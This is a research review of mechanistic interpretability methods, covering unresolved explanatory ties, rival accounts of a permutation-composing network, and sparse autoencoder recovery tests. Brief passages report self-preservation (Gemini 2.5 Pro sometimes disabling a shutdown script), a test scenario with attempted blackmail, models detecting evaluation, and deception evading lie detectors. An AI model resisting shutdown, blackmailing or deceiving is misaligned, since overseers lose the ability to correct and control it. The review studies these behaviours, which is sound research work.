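Mechanistic Validity proposes that researchers record an unbroken tie as a result. To give the verdict "underdetermined", they must state every competing hypothesis with its predictions, list the evidence for each, explain why this evidence doesn't separate them, and name at least one experiment that would. For example, certain attention heads in GPT-2's name-completion circuit might suppress the repeated name, or they might just attend to "sink" tokens, which attract attention by default. Both accounts predict the observed attention, and the proposed experiment is to intervene on the sink tokens. The verdict is separate from the strength of the evidence, so a claim can have good causal support and still be underdetermined.

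The Mechanistic Validity framework also requires teams to test at least one alternative circuit and one alternative interpretation, then either reject them or report the claim as underdetermined. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes letter grades for claims and a tool that uses a language model to check a written circuit explanation for evidence on each item of a checklist. Researchers would still have to run any tests the tool found missing.

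Naming the deciding experiment is useful only if running it is feasible. Researchers can often estimate the effort in advance, He and colleagues argue, because it depends on how far the claimed mechanism is from the nearest one that would make the claim false. In the rotated two-neuron network of Geiger and colleagues, no intervention distinguishes the accounts, so there would be no deciding experiment to enter on the form. The verdict also covers only the rivals that someone has thought of. Méloux and colleagues counted tens of thousands of readings of one tiny network, and readers of a report that names two might assume there are no others. Even so, naming two would have been more honest than filing any one of the conflicting claims that Mahale generated for regulators.

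### When tied explanations meet new inputs

Leaving a tie unbroken is riskier if the explanations agree on every tested input but not on new ones. Suppose that on unfamiliar inputs to the copying network, h₁ stops following x and stays at 0. The network still gives the right output, because the output doesn't depend on h₁. Copying h₃ from a run on 5 into a run on 1 still changes the output to 5, but doing the same along the direction (1, 1, 0) leaves it at 1. A safety control that used this direction would fail without warning, even though it had worked in every test.

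Real methods fail in similar ways. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that edits revert when someone paraphrases the question, steering vectors become miscalibrated on unfamiliar inputs, and probes stop working when the data change. They argue that success on a proxy task justifies confidence elsewhere only if it rules out explanations that would pass the proxy but fail at the real goal. Kästner and Crook (2024) go further in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, arguing that safety requires a functional understanding of the whole system and that explaining it piece by piece does not provide one.

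Google DeepMind's team accepts the danger but not the conclusion. The team warns that a lie detector might catch only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and so pass a benchmark while missing strategic deception. It recommends continuing to look for ways the proxy could mislead and testing on different data. The team also has a reason to doubt that interpretable explanations are safer. It had predicted that classifiers built on SAE latents would handle unfamiliar inputs better because people could understand them, but this was mostly false. Joshi and colleagues interpret similar failures as a lack of identification, because the training data hadn't determined which features would generalise. On either reading, researchers still need to test on new inputs, even when an explanation is readable.

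The pragmatists also reply that nobody can yet provide the alternative. They consider near-complete reverse-engineering far out of reach, and Joshi and colleagues concede that guarantees about individual cases are exceptionally hard to get. In a 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, Rob Wiblin summarised the hope as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and using other techniques to fill the gaps.

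Pragmatists also break ties when the answer matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, which could have been misaligned or more benign behaviour. Researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. They then told it in the prompt that shutdown took precedence over its task, and it always complied. This experiment decided between the two explanations without requiring an account of the model's internal steps.

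### Whether usefulness is a prior

Usefulness is a value in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense, and it need not involve any belief about the mechanism. A team can stay neutral about why a steering vector works if it uses the vector only on the same model and the kind of prompts it has already tested. If the team expects the vector to work on a new model or in an unfamiliar situation, it assumes that whatever made the vector work will still be present. Since the tests so far fit several mechanisms, that assumption depends on a prior.

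According to Google DeepMind, many steering vectors in Anthropic's work on Claude completely stopped the model from saying that it was being tested, but did not lead it to attempt blackmail in the test scenario, as others did. Because the vectors did equally well on the first measure, the researchers had to investigate further to understand what was happening. Google DeepMind advises trying the simplest methods first, which saves time but also means that teams often choose among equally useful tools by simplicity.

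When researchers treat the intervention with the largest effect as the best evidence of how the network works, they turn usefulness into a prior about mechanisms. Tanyel and Ayvaz give a good reason not to. Ranking methods by effect size puts first the methods whose training objective pushes the output hardest, and it can lead researchers to a place in the network where copying the whole state changes nothing.

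## Three accounts of one network that multiplies permutations

Three teams have given different explanations of how the same kind of small network learns to combine permutations, which are rearrangements of a fixed number of items. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the network multiplies matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment and concluded that the network sorts permutations into sets called cosets. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found structure that both earlier teams had missed.

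This case is probably the field's best record of a tie between mechanisms that was partly resolved. The teams used the same task and architecture, they could test every possible input, and mathematicians understand the task completely.

### Permutations, cosets and matrices

Three items start in the order A B C. One permutation reverses the order, and another swaps the items in the first two places. Reversing and then swapping gives C B A and then B C A, while swapping and then reversing gives B A C and then C A B. Unlike in addition, the order of the two steps matters.

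A subgroup is a set of permutations that we cannot leave by combining its members. "Do nothing" and "swap the first two places" form one, because both leave the third place alone. If we follow every permutation with each member of this subgroup, the six permutations of three items fall into three pairs:

{ABC, BAC}, {ACB, CAB}, {BCA, CBA}

These pairs are cosets, and the members of each have the same item in last place. If we apply the subgroup's members first instead, we get different pairs, and the members of each pair send item C to the same place. A coset of this kind partially describes a permutation, specifying only where one item goes.

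A matrix representation assigns a matrix to every permutation, so that combining two permutations corresponds to multiplying their matrices. For the swap and the reversal, with semicolons between rows:

[0 1 0; 1 0 0; 0 0 1] × [0 0 1; 0 1 0; 1 0 0] = [0 1 0; 0 0 1; 1 0 0]

The matrix on the right turns the list A, B, C into B, C, A. These matrices are partly redundant because none of them changes a list whose entries are all equal. Removing that part leaves 2 × 2 matrices that we cannot break down further, so they form an irreducible representation. In this representation the three items are the corners of an equilateral triangle, and the permutations rotate or flip it. Another irreducible representation uses a single number, +1 for permutations made from an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest.

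All three teams focused on permutations of five items. There are 120 such permutations and therefore 14,400 ordered pairs. Removing the redundancy from the 5 × 5 permutation matrices leaves the "standard" representation, which uses 4 × 4 matrices.

The network has one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Each neuron has one list of 120 numbers for the first permutation and another for the second. It adds the two numbers for the current pair and replaces a negative total with zero (the ReLU step). The result then raises or lowers the score of every possible answer, according to a third list. For inputs a and b and a candidate answer c, the score is

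score(c) = bias(c) + Σᵢ uᵢ(c) × ReLU(lᵢ(a) + rᵢ(b)),

where lᵢ, rᵢ and uᵢ are the lists for neuron i, and bias(c) is a fixed number. The network's answer is the permutation with the highest score. Explaining the network means explaining what is in these lists and how they work together.

### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai and colleagues proposed three steps:

1. Look up the matrices for a and b.
2. Multiply them, which gives the matrix for "a, then b".
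3. For every candidate c, multiply the result by the matrix that undoes c, and add up the numbers on the diagonal.

If c is right, undoing it puts every item back where it started. This gives the identity matrix, which has the largest possible diagonal sum. With 5 × 5 permutation matrices, the sum counts how many items c puts in the right place. The right answer scores 5, and a wrong one scores at most 3 because it misplaces at least two items. In the standard representation, each score is one lower.

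Their most detailed evidence came from one network. The scores predicted by the standard and the even-odd representations together explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores. Keeping only the explained part reduced the loss on test pairs by 70%. The lists for the inputs varied in only 17 of 120 possible independent directions, exactly the number these two representations need. The researchers could also recover the entries of the product matrix from the neurons' activity. Removing the standard representation's part of that activity raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

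The account does not fully explain step 2. A neuron of this kind can only add two numbers and cut off negative totals, so it cannot multiply matrices directly. Chughtai and colleagues worked out how neurons could multiply in the even-odd case, where each matrix is a single number. For the standard representation, they showed that information about the product was present, but not how the network computed it. Only 11.3% of the variation in the relevant neurons corresponded to the product, while 76.7% corresponded to a or b alone and the rest to none of these.

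### Tracking where each item lands

Stander and colleagues also noticed early on that the networks concentrated on a few representations. But when they plotted the numbers that one neuron assigned to the 120 permutations of five items, they found only a handful of values, one for each coset of a 20-member subgroup. The group of these permutations has 156 subgroups, few enough to check every neuron against all of them. Across 128 networks for five items and 100 for six, more than 99% of neurons met the researchers' threshold for concentrating on cosets, and most assigned almost exactly the same number to every permutation in a coset.

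The easiest neurons to understand track one item and one place. Suppose a neuron detects whether item 1 ends up in place 5. The first permutation moves item 1 to some place, and the second moves the contents of one place to place 5. Item 1 ends up in place 5 only if these two places are the same. The neuron can detect this if the five places have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in its first list and the opposite values in its second, because the total is then 0 only when the places match. If item 1 moves to place 2 and the second permutation moves the contents of place 2 to place 5, the total is 2 − 2 = 0. If the second permutation moves the contents of place 4 there instead, the total is 2 + 2 = 4.

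The total is zero if item 1 lands in place 5 and nonzero otherwise. ReLU turns negative totals into zero, so the network also needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. When either neuron is active, it lowers the score of every answer that puts item 1 in place 5. If the network has such a pair for each of the 25 combinations of item and place, the right answer is the only one whose score no active neuron lowers.

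This mechanism would produce much of what Chughtai and colleagues had found. Each entry of a permutation matrix is 1 if a given item lands in a given place and 0 otherwise. Neurons that detect where items land therefore carry the entries of the product matrix, even if the network never multiplies matrices. Counting the items that c puts in the right place also gives the same number as adding up the diagonal. Stander and colleagues concluded that most of the earlier evidence fits their account equally well. They found the rest of that evidence, the look-up table and the matrix multiplication, only for the even-odd representation.

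They also reported a finding that the matrix account does not predict. Neurons tracking the same coset had similar output lists, with an average correlation of 81.4%. Neurons tracking different cosets of the same type had a correlation of about zero, even though they often belonged to the same representation.

Their remaining evidence came from interventions, which Wu and colleagues later repeated on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, these networks cannot sort numbers into useful cosets. Each figure is the average accuracy of 128 networks:

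| Change to the network | Permutations of five items | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the lists for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the signs for one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs for both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Use absolute values instead of ReLU | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise centred on +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise centred on −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

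Every change affected both tasks in the same direction. Stander and colleagues had regarded the result for absolute values as especially telling, because the loss fell even though the network had not been trained to use them. The loss also fell in the networks that add, from 0.0711 to 0.0045. Wu and colleagues explain this without cosets. ReLU(x) equals half of x plus half of its absolute value, and the plain x terms cancel when the network adds up its neurons. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value therefore roughly doubles the scores, which makes a network that is already right more confident.

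The control removes most of the support these interventions gave to the coset account, because a network without cosets reacts the same way. The result does not count against the observation that the permutation networks concentrate on cosets, which Wu and colleagues confirmed in every network they examined.

### One set of heights for every neuron

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five items and studied how each neuron's three lists fit together. In the standard representation, the five items are the corners of a regular four-dimensional shape, just as three items are the corners of a triangle. Every permutation rearranges these corners. Wu and colleagues call such a set of points a ρ-set, after the usual symbol for a representation.

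In the coset account, a neuron could give the five places any five different values. Wu and colleagues found a rule in which the values are the positions of the shape's five corners along a line drawn through it. In the networks that follow this rule fully, all the neurons in the circuit use the same line. The corners also determine the output lists, which the coset account had left largely open.

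We can work through a version with three items by hand. The three places have heights 1, 0 and −1, and there are nine neurons, one for each combination of item and place. Each neuron takes the height of the place whose contents the second permutation moves to the neuron's place, subtracts the height of the place its item reaches after the first permutation, and replaces a negative result with zero. An active neuron lowers the score of every answer that puts its item in its place by the amount of its activity, and raises all other scores by half that amount.

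For any pair of inputs, the nine neurons together cover every ordered pair of heights once. Three neurons are active each time, with values 1, 1 and 2, and the inputs only affect which three. The right answer scores 2, half the sum of these values, because none of the three neurons counts against it. The five wrong answers score 0.5, 0.5, −1, −1 and −1. All 36 pairs of inputs give the same six scores in some order, so checking one pair is enough.

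For the same case, the matrix account predicts 2 for the right answer and 0, 0, 0, −1 and −1 for the wrong ones. The predictions differ, but the matrix account would still explain 80% of the variation in this circuit's scores. Uneven heights may therefore account for part of the 15% that Chughtai and colleagues could not explain in their much larger network.

Wu and colleagues also worked out how the three teams' observations are related. Chughtai and colleagues observed that a neuron's list for one input can lie within a single irreducible representation, and Stander and colleagues observed that it can be constant on cosets. Neither property implies the other. For example, a list could give 1 to every permutation that puts item 1 in place 5 and 0 to the rest. This list is constant on cosets, but its average is above zero, so part of it belongs to the trivial representation, which treats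 all permutations alike. The diagonal sum for the standard representation lies within one representation, but it reaches its maximum only at the do-nothing permutation, so it cannot be constant on cosets.

A list has both properties exactly when it comes from a ρ-set, so for any single list, the new account adds nothing to the two old observations combined. It does explain how a neuron's lists fit together and how the neurons combine. The two observations were compatible, but the teams had inferred conflicting algorithms, each from its own observation.

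The ρ-set account also helps explain a puzzling result from 2023. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to prefer representations with small matrices, which they considered simpler. But two irreducible representations have 4 × 4 matrices, and the networks learned the standard one much more often than the other. The smallest ρ-set for the standard representation has 5 points, so a complete circuit needs 5² = 25 neurons. The smallest for the other has 10 points, so its circuit needs 100 neurons. Wu and colleagues report that the size of the smallest ρ-set predicts how often networks learn each representation, while the size of the matrices does not. Researchers could have predicted this from a preference for simplicity if they had measured simplicity by the number of neurons, but they had to understand the mechanism first to know that number.

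The match is incomplete. One of the representations with 5 × 5 matrices needs 12 points and therefore 144 neurons, more than these networks have. Some of the 2023 networks still learned that representation, so they must have used an incomplete circuit or a different mechanism.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu and colleagues compared the accounts using compact proofs, a method that *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested on small transformers trained to find the largest of several numbers. Researchers turn an explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the network. This minimum has to hold even if the explanation is wrong, and the program should be faster than testing every input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate this method highest, but Jaburi also worked on the permutation study, so their endorsement is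 not independent.

The program has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find a lower limit on the margin by which its right answers beat its wrong ones.
3. Find an upper limit on how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than the difference. The real network must be right on all of them.

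With the ρ-set account, step 2 takes very little computation because one pair of inputs stands for all 14,400. The whole program took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for testing every pair. The 0.75 seconds excludes the time needed to find each network's ρ-sets. The researchers repeated this delicate step several times per network and kept the version with the best guarantee, which is legitimate because every version gives a valid guarantee.

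Testing every pair gave a mean accuracy of 100%. The mean guarantee was 50.4% for the ρ-set account and 0% for the coset account. The ρ-set guarantee was near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found 45 networks that did not fit their account. In some, the neurons used different lines to measure the heights. These networks also had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had reached a poor solution. In others, the circuit lacked neurons for some pairs of corners.

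The mean guarantee was 91.7% on the 55 networks without these faults. Those networks were selected because they fit the account, so 50.4% is a better measure of how much the account explains. By the same criteria, the account fitted 52% of networks for permutations of four items, but only 22% for the even permutations of five. Wu and colleagues also tried to derive limits on the loss, which reflects how confident a network is in its answers, but got no useful results.

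All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier teams had observed, so a researcher who checked only those properties would have thought they understood every network. The failed guarantees showed Wu and colleagues which networks their own explanation didn't cover.

The coset account's 0% needs more care to interpret because the account leaves many details open, such as the values a neuron gives to each place. The program had to use the worst case for all of them, so the possible difference in step 3 far exceeded the margin in step 2. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a similar obstacle, in which small errors without any pattern compound until the guarantee becomes worthless. The coset account also omits the bias term, so Wu and colleagues trained networks without one, but the guarantee was still 0%.

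They do not treat this as a refutation. A tight guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a weak one may only mean that the program's assumptions were more pessimistic than necessary. No formal rule governs how to translate an informal explanation into a program, and here the proponents of one account wrote the program for its rival. They did not report a program for the matrix account, which does not specify how the neurons multiply.

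### What led each team to its account

Chughtai and colleagues started from the clock, a known circuit that is a special case of multiplying representation matrices. The same method works for permutations. Most of their tests followed those of the study that discovered the clock, and checked whether the new network contained the parts that the method requires. The network did contain them, but Stander and colleagues pointed out that other mechanisms would also produce most of those parts.

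The preference for concepts that people recognise played a larger part in the coset account. Stander and colleagues write that they saw the concentration on representations first and could "attach semantic meaning" to it only after further investigation. "Item 1 is in place 5" is easier to grasp than an entry in a 4 × 4 matrix. They had also looked at the neurons' values without first translating them into representations, and the matrix account gave no reason to expect what they saw.

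Wu and colleagues also used familiarity, but only to generate a hypothesis. They guessed that the matrix behind a neuron's output list would be proportional to the product of the matrices behind its two input lists, because a circuit for modular addition has that form. They then measured the relation and found that it held. They used simplicity later, to judge the finished accounts, because a compact proof has to be fast.

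None of these preferences settled the dispute. Researchers made progress by measuring relations between the lists that nobody had checked before, and by using a test that a vague explanation would fail. The evidence now favours a more detailed account than either original account for about half the networks, but nobody yet has a complete explanation for the other half.

### Proofs, and an extension that leaves out the dispute

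Later theory supports part of the ρ-set account. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that training drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation and makes its output matrix proportional to the product of its two input matrices, a relation Wu and colleagues had guessed. All three matrices end up with rank one, as Wu and colleagues had measured. The proof covers networks that square their inputs instead of using ReLU and that train on every pair, and it uses an approximation that holds while the scores are small.

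Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, studied networks that combine longer sequences. They proved, under some assumptions, that two-layer networks with very small initial weights learn one representation at a time. They credit Wu and colleagues with unifying the matrix and coset accounts, and they describe the rank-one matrices in their own construction as essentially equivalent to ρ-sets. This overstates the similarity, because a rank-one matrix can give all 120 permutations different values, whereas a neuron built from a ρ-set gives the same value to every permutation in a coset. Both proofs support the part of the account based on representations, but neither explains why the neurons concentrate on cosets.

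*Multiplication Beyond Groups* (Chen, Hasan and colleagues, July 2026) extended the matrix account to multiplication modulo 165. This task is harder because some multiplications cannot be undone. Modulo 15, for example, 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 both equal 12, so we cannot tell from the result which number was multiplied by 3. The third step of the matrix account requires undoing multiplication by the candidate answer, so it fails for answers like 12.

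Chen and colleagues propose that the network first sorts numbers by the largest factor they share with the modulus. Modulo 15, the numbers whose largest shared factor is 3 are 3, 6, 9 and 12. Within this class 6 behaves like 1, since multiplying any member by 6 leaves it unchanged. Multiplying by 3 therefore undoes multiplying by 12, because 12 × 3 = 36, which is 6 modulo 15. The third step works again when each class has its own set of inverses.

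In a transformer trained on multiplication modulo 165, this account explained between 71.2% and 99.4% of the variation in scores for the reported pairings of classes. The lowest figure was for pairs in which multiplication by either number can be undone, where the original matrix account should apply unchanged. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is "only correlational" and leave for later work how individual neurons combine the two inputs, the step on which the earlier teams disagreed.

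They hardly treat the other accounts as rivals. They cite Stander and colleagues alongside Chughtai and colleagues as a source of representation-based algorithms, without mentioning that the two teams disagree, and they do not cite Wu and colleagues at all. Yet the objection from 2024 also applies to their results. The larger classes contain subgroups, so neurons could sort numbers into cosets and still produce scores that match the matrix account's predictions. Their main analysis does not test for this.

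## Tests on data with planted features

The networks that combine permutations are small enough for researchers to check an explanation on every input. Nobody can do that for a language model, so researchers who train SAEs on one have no list of its real features to compare with their results. They can instead build artificial activations from features they have chosen, train an SAE on these activations, and see whether it finds the features.

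### How researchers build the data and score the result

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues built activations with 100 dimensions out of 3,200 features, each of which is a random direction. For every activation, a program decides independently whether each feature is present, gives the present ones random strengths, and adds them up:

x = b₁c₁f₁ + b₂c₂f₂ + … + b₃₂₀₀c₃₂₀₀f₃₂₀₀

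Here fᵢ is the direction of feature i, cᵢ is its strength, and bᵢ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. In the simpler of two versions, every feature has a 0.625% chance of being present, so 20 are present on average. The researchers made the task as easy as they could by giving each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones.

A feature's recovery score is the cosine similarity between its direction and that of the nearest latent, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Korznikov and colleagues count a feature as recovered if it scores at least 0.8. A latent that merges two perpendicular features equally has a similarity of only 0.71 to each, so it recovers neither. An SAE that had learned nothing would still score above zero, because the nearest of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions typically has a similarity of about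 0.34 to a given feature.

Data with planted features are sparse and linear by construction, which matches the assumptions behind sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Failure on these data is therefore stronger evidence against a method than success is for it. An SAE that fails will probably also fail on a language model, unless the artificial task is harder in some other way. Success suggests that the SAE will work on a language model only if the model meets the same assumptions.

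### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

The researchers compared TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. BatchTopK is like TopK but fixes only the average number of active latents per input across a batch. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct the input from the first few latents alone, then from larger and larger portions of its dictionary.

TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features, and the other three SAEs recovered almost none. BatchTopK, for example, found 3. Yet these three SAEs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, which Korznikov and colleagues note that researchers would normally consider reasonably strong.

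With the true strengths, the planted features reproduce the activations perfectly and are as sparse as the wrong dictionaries' codes, so a preference for accurate and sparse codes favours the planted features over the wrong dictionaries. The three SAEs missed this better solution, and TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find it. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its strict limit leaves less room for alternatives. That is plausible, although BatchTopK's looser limit more closely matches data in which the number of active features varies.

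In the second version, some features occur once in about 16 inputs and others once in about 300,000, which is closer to what researchers find in language models. All four SAEs had an explained variance of 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, almost exclusively the most frequent ones.

These percentages weight rare and common features equally. With this range of frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% for about 99%. A TopK SAE that recovered exactly the most common 43% would miss only about 1% of occurrences, but it would not help someone looking for a rare feature.

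### Random baselines on a real model

On a real model, researchers rely on indirect measures of quality, such as how well people or other models can describe the latents. Heap and colleagues had tested such measures by randomising the language model. Korznikov and colleagues left the model alone and randomised part of the SAE instead. An SAE's encoder determines how active each latent is, and its decoder contains the latents' directions. The researchers trained three handicapped versions on Gemma 2 2B:

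- In the frozen decoder, the directions stay at their random starting values.
- In the frozen encoder, the weights that activate the latents stay random, and only the thresholds and the decoder can learn.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move but must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction.

The best of these baselines came close to the fully trained SAE on each measure. Descriptions of the baseline's latents predicted their activity with 0.87 accuracy, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE. A single baseline latent classified texts, for example by language or topic, with 0.69 accuracy, compared with 0.72. For the editing test, the researchers replaced latent values for "Paris" with those for another city, such as Tokyo. An edit scored well if the model then placed Paris in Japan but still treated French as its language. The baseline scored 0.73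 and the trained SAE 0.72.

No single baseline did this well on everything, as the results for BatchTopK show:

| Version | Explained variance | Classifying with one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of up to 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to the starting one, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions rarely have a similarity above 0.06, so 0.6 is a substantial match. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of matching a given feature exactly, but a partial match may be enough to pass the editing test. The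 fully frozen decoder is a cleaner control, and its editing score was much lower than the trained SAE's.

Across two models and several layers, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than a baseline in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on classification and 20 of 30 on editing. Training therefore does affect these measures, but the difference in classification is often so small that a good score is only weak evidence that the latents are real features.

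Frozen versions of TopK also scored close to the trained version. The researchers infer that TopK's success on artificial data came from the simplified set-up. This doesn't follow, because we can't determine whether TopK found Gemma's real features using measures that barely distinguish trained SAEs from frozen ones. Their evidence better supports their more general conclusion, which is a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

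### Features that depend on one another

Real features are seldom independent. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a standard artificial dataset with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, of which 34 are active on average. About two-thirds of the features belong to family trees. A feature like "golden retriever" can be active only when its parent, "dog", is active, and features with the same parent are never active together. The dataset also includes looser correlations between features. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because a language model probably has more features than any SAE has latents.

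Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair each latent with a different feature before averaging the similarities, so one latent cannot count as a match for two features. They also test each latent as a detector of the feature it most resembles, using the F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms. Matryoshka SAEs scored highest, at about 0.88. Classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained the information needed to detect those features.

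Reconstruction was a misleading guide to which SAE's latents best matched the planted features. Matryoshka SAEs had the best match but reconstructed the activations poorly. The best reconstruction came from matching pursuit, which picks the latent that best fits the activations, subtracts its contribution, and then fits another latent to what is left. The latents of SAEs using this method matched the planted features poorly.

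Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then put the same number of features into fewer dimensions, which makes the features' directions overlap more. The other SAEs explained less of the variance, as expected, but the matching pursuit SAE explained more while recovering the features less well. They conclude that it was exploiting accidental overlaps between directions. A team that chose the SAE with the best reconstruction would have chosen the matching pursuit SAE.

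Korznikov and colleagues ran their four SAEs on the same dataset, and Matryoshka came last. With 20 active latents, its average similarity to the true features was 0.31, compared with 0.64 for TopK, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had not included. The teams trained their SAEs differently, so the ranking of architectures probably depends on the training settings as well as the data.

The two datasets also differ in how much their features overlap. In SynthSAEBench, a feature's similarity to its closest neighbour averages about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. For 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the average is about 0.36. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, because real features are correlated. But real features may also overlap much less,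 which would make the task easier, so the failure rates they report may not apply to language models.

### Three reasons why recovery fails

An SAE may miss the planted features because the preference for sparse codes is wrong for the data, because the training objective doesn't express that preference properly, or because the SAE doesn't reach the objective's optimum.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example in which we can see all three. It uses the arrangement described earlier, with features A, B and C at 120 degrees to one another in two neurons. Suppose all three are present at different strengths:

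| Code | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True strengths | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Sparsest code that fits exactly | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Best code under the usual penalty, with λ = 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Output of the SAE's encoder | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

Equal amounts of A, B and C cancel out, so the true strengths and the sparsest code give the neurons the same values. Preferring sparsity therefore selects the wrong answer here, and the neurons' values can't be used to correct it. The usual penalty adds a second error because it applies to total activity, which also shrinks the latents that should be active. The encoder adds a third because it reads each direction in one step, without correcting for overlap with the others. B's own signal is 0.5, but the overlap with A and C subtracts 0.5, leaving zero.

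Cui and colleagues prove that their SAE, which has no sparsity penalty and uses the same weights for its encoder and decoder, is guaranteed to give the right feature strengths only when features are so rare that two almost never occur together. The theorem limits how accurately such an SAE can measure the features on a given input, but not its ability to find them. In the example, the SAE's directions are exactly right, so it would get a perfect recovery score.

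#### When the preference is wrong

Training for sparsity can also produce the wrong directions. Suppose "dog" never occurs without "animal". A dictionary with one latent for "animal" and another for "animal and dog" needs only one active latent for a dog, whereas the true dictionary needs two. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, cites a proof that the best sparse dictionary for such a pair merges the features in this way, so even perfect training would not recover the true dictionary.

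Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a result that supports the preference for sparsity. They assume that a model's activations are sparse sums of features, and that every combination of features up to the sparsity limit occurs. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary that reconstructs the activations exactly can describe all inputs with fewer active latents than the true features need, and an exact dictionary with fewer latents in total must use at least twice as many at once on some inputs. For example, a dictionary might save space by having one word for "tree beside a sidewalk", but describing a tree on its own would then take a second word meaning "without the sidewalk". The features "dog" and "animal" don't satisfy the second assumption, because "dog" never occurs without "animal". Whether sparsity picks the true features therefore depends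 on which features occur without each other.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg also prove that an SAE with too few latents should recover the most common features first, and that a large enough one should recover both parent and child features. They tested this on two models that turn text into vectors. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents, which is good evidence for a stable core of features. But the proofs assume that training gets within a constant factor of the lowest possible error, which may not hold for ordinary SAEs.

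#### When the objective or the encoder is at fault

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) keeps the preference for sparsity but removes the encoder. For each input, an optimisation routine searches for the best code under the usual sparsity penalty. A second step refits the strengths of the active latents without that penalty, which in the example above would turn 0.3 and 0.1 back into 0.4 and 0.2. The method also penalises latents that are active together and point in similar directions.

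The method recovered nearly all the features in each of 16 artificial datasets, which had between 3,072 and 12,288 independent features. Ordinary SAEs did well when the features were few and had similar frequencies, and much worse otherwise. With equal frequencies, for example, TopK's average similarity to the true features fell from 0.98 with 3,072 features to 0.18 with 12,288. The preference for sparsity was therefore adequate for these datasets, and ordinary SAEs failed for other reasons.

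Both the objective and the encoder seem to be involved. On activations from Pythia, searching for each code without refitting left 9,767 of 12,288 latents unused, while refitting left none unused, which suggests that shrinkage from the penalty matters. The shortfall from using a quick encoder instead of a full search is called the amortisation gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) says that only a sufficiently flexible and well-trained encoder can close it. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says that the practical proofs of unique recovery apply only to full solutions of the sparse-coding problem, which an SAE's near-linear encoder is probably too simple to learn.

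Replacing the encoder after training helps only if the SAE has already learned the right directions. When Choi and colleagues did this for a ReLU SAE with 3,072 features, the correlation between its codes and the true ones rose from 0.83 to 0.98. With 12,288 features, it rose only from 0.16 to 0.17. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) likewise found that a better encoder could not make up for poorly learned directions. The encoder's errors probably matter most during training, when the SAE uses the faulty codes to adjust its directions.

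A more thorough search doesn't always help. Matching pursuit also replaces the one-step encoder, but it did badly on SynthSAEBench. Choi and colleagues used independent features and gave the dictionary the right number of latents, so their results don't show whether the method they tested would still find the true features if those features formed hierarchies and there were too few latents.

#### When training settles somewhere else

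Plascencia trained 200 ReLU SAEs with the usual penalty on data with 256 planted features in 64 dimensions. On average, no more than about eight features were active at a time. The SAEs were trained in ten configurations, which differed in the size of the penalty, the number of latents, and the share of features in parent-child pairs.

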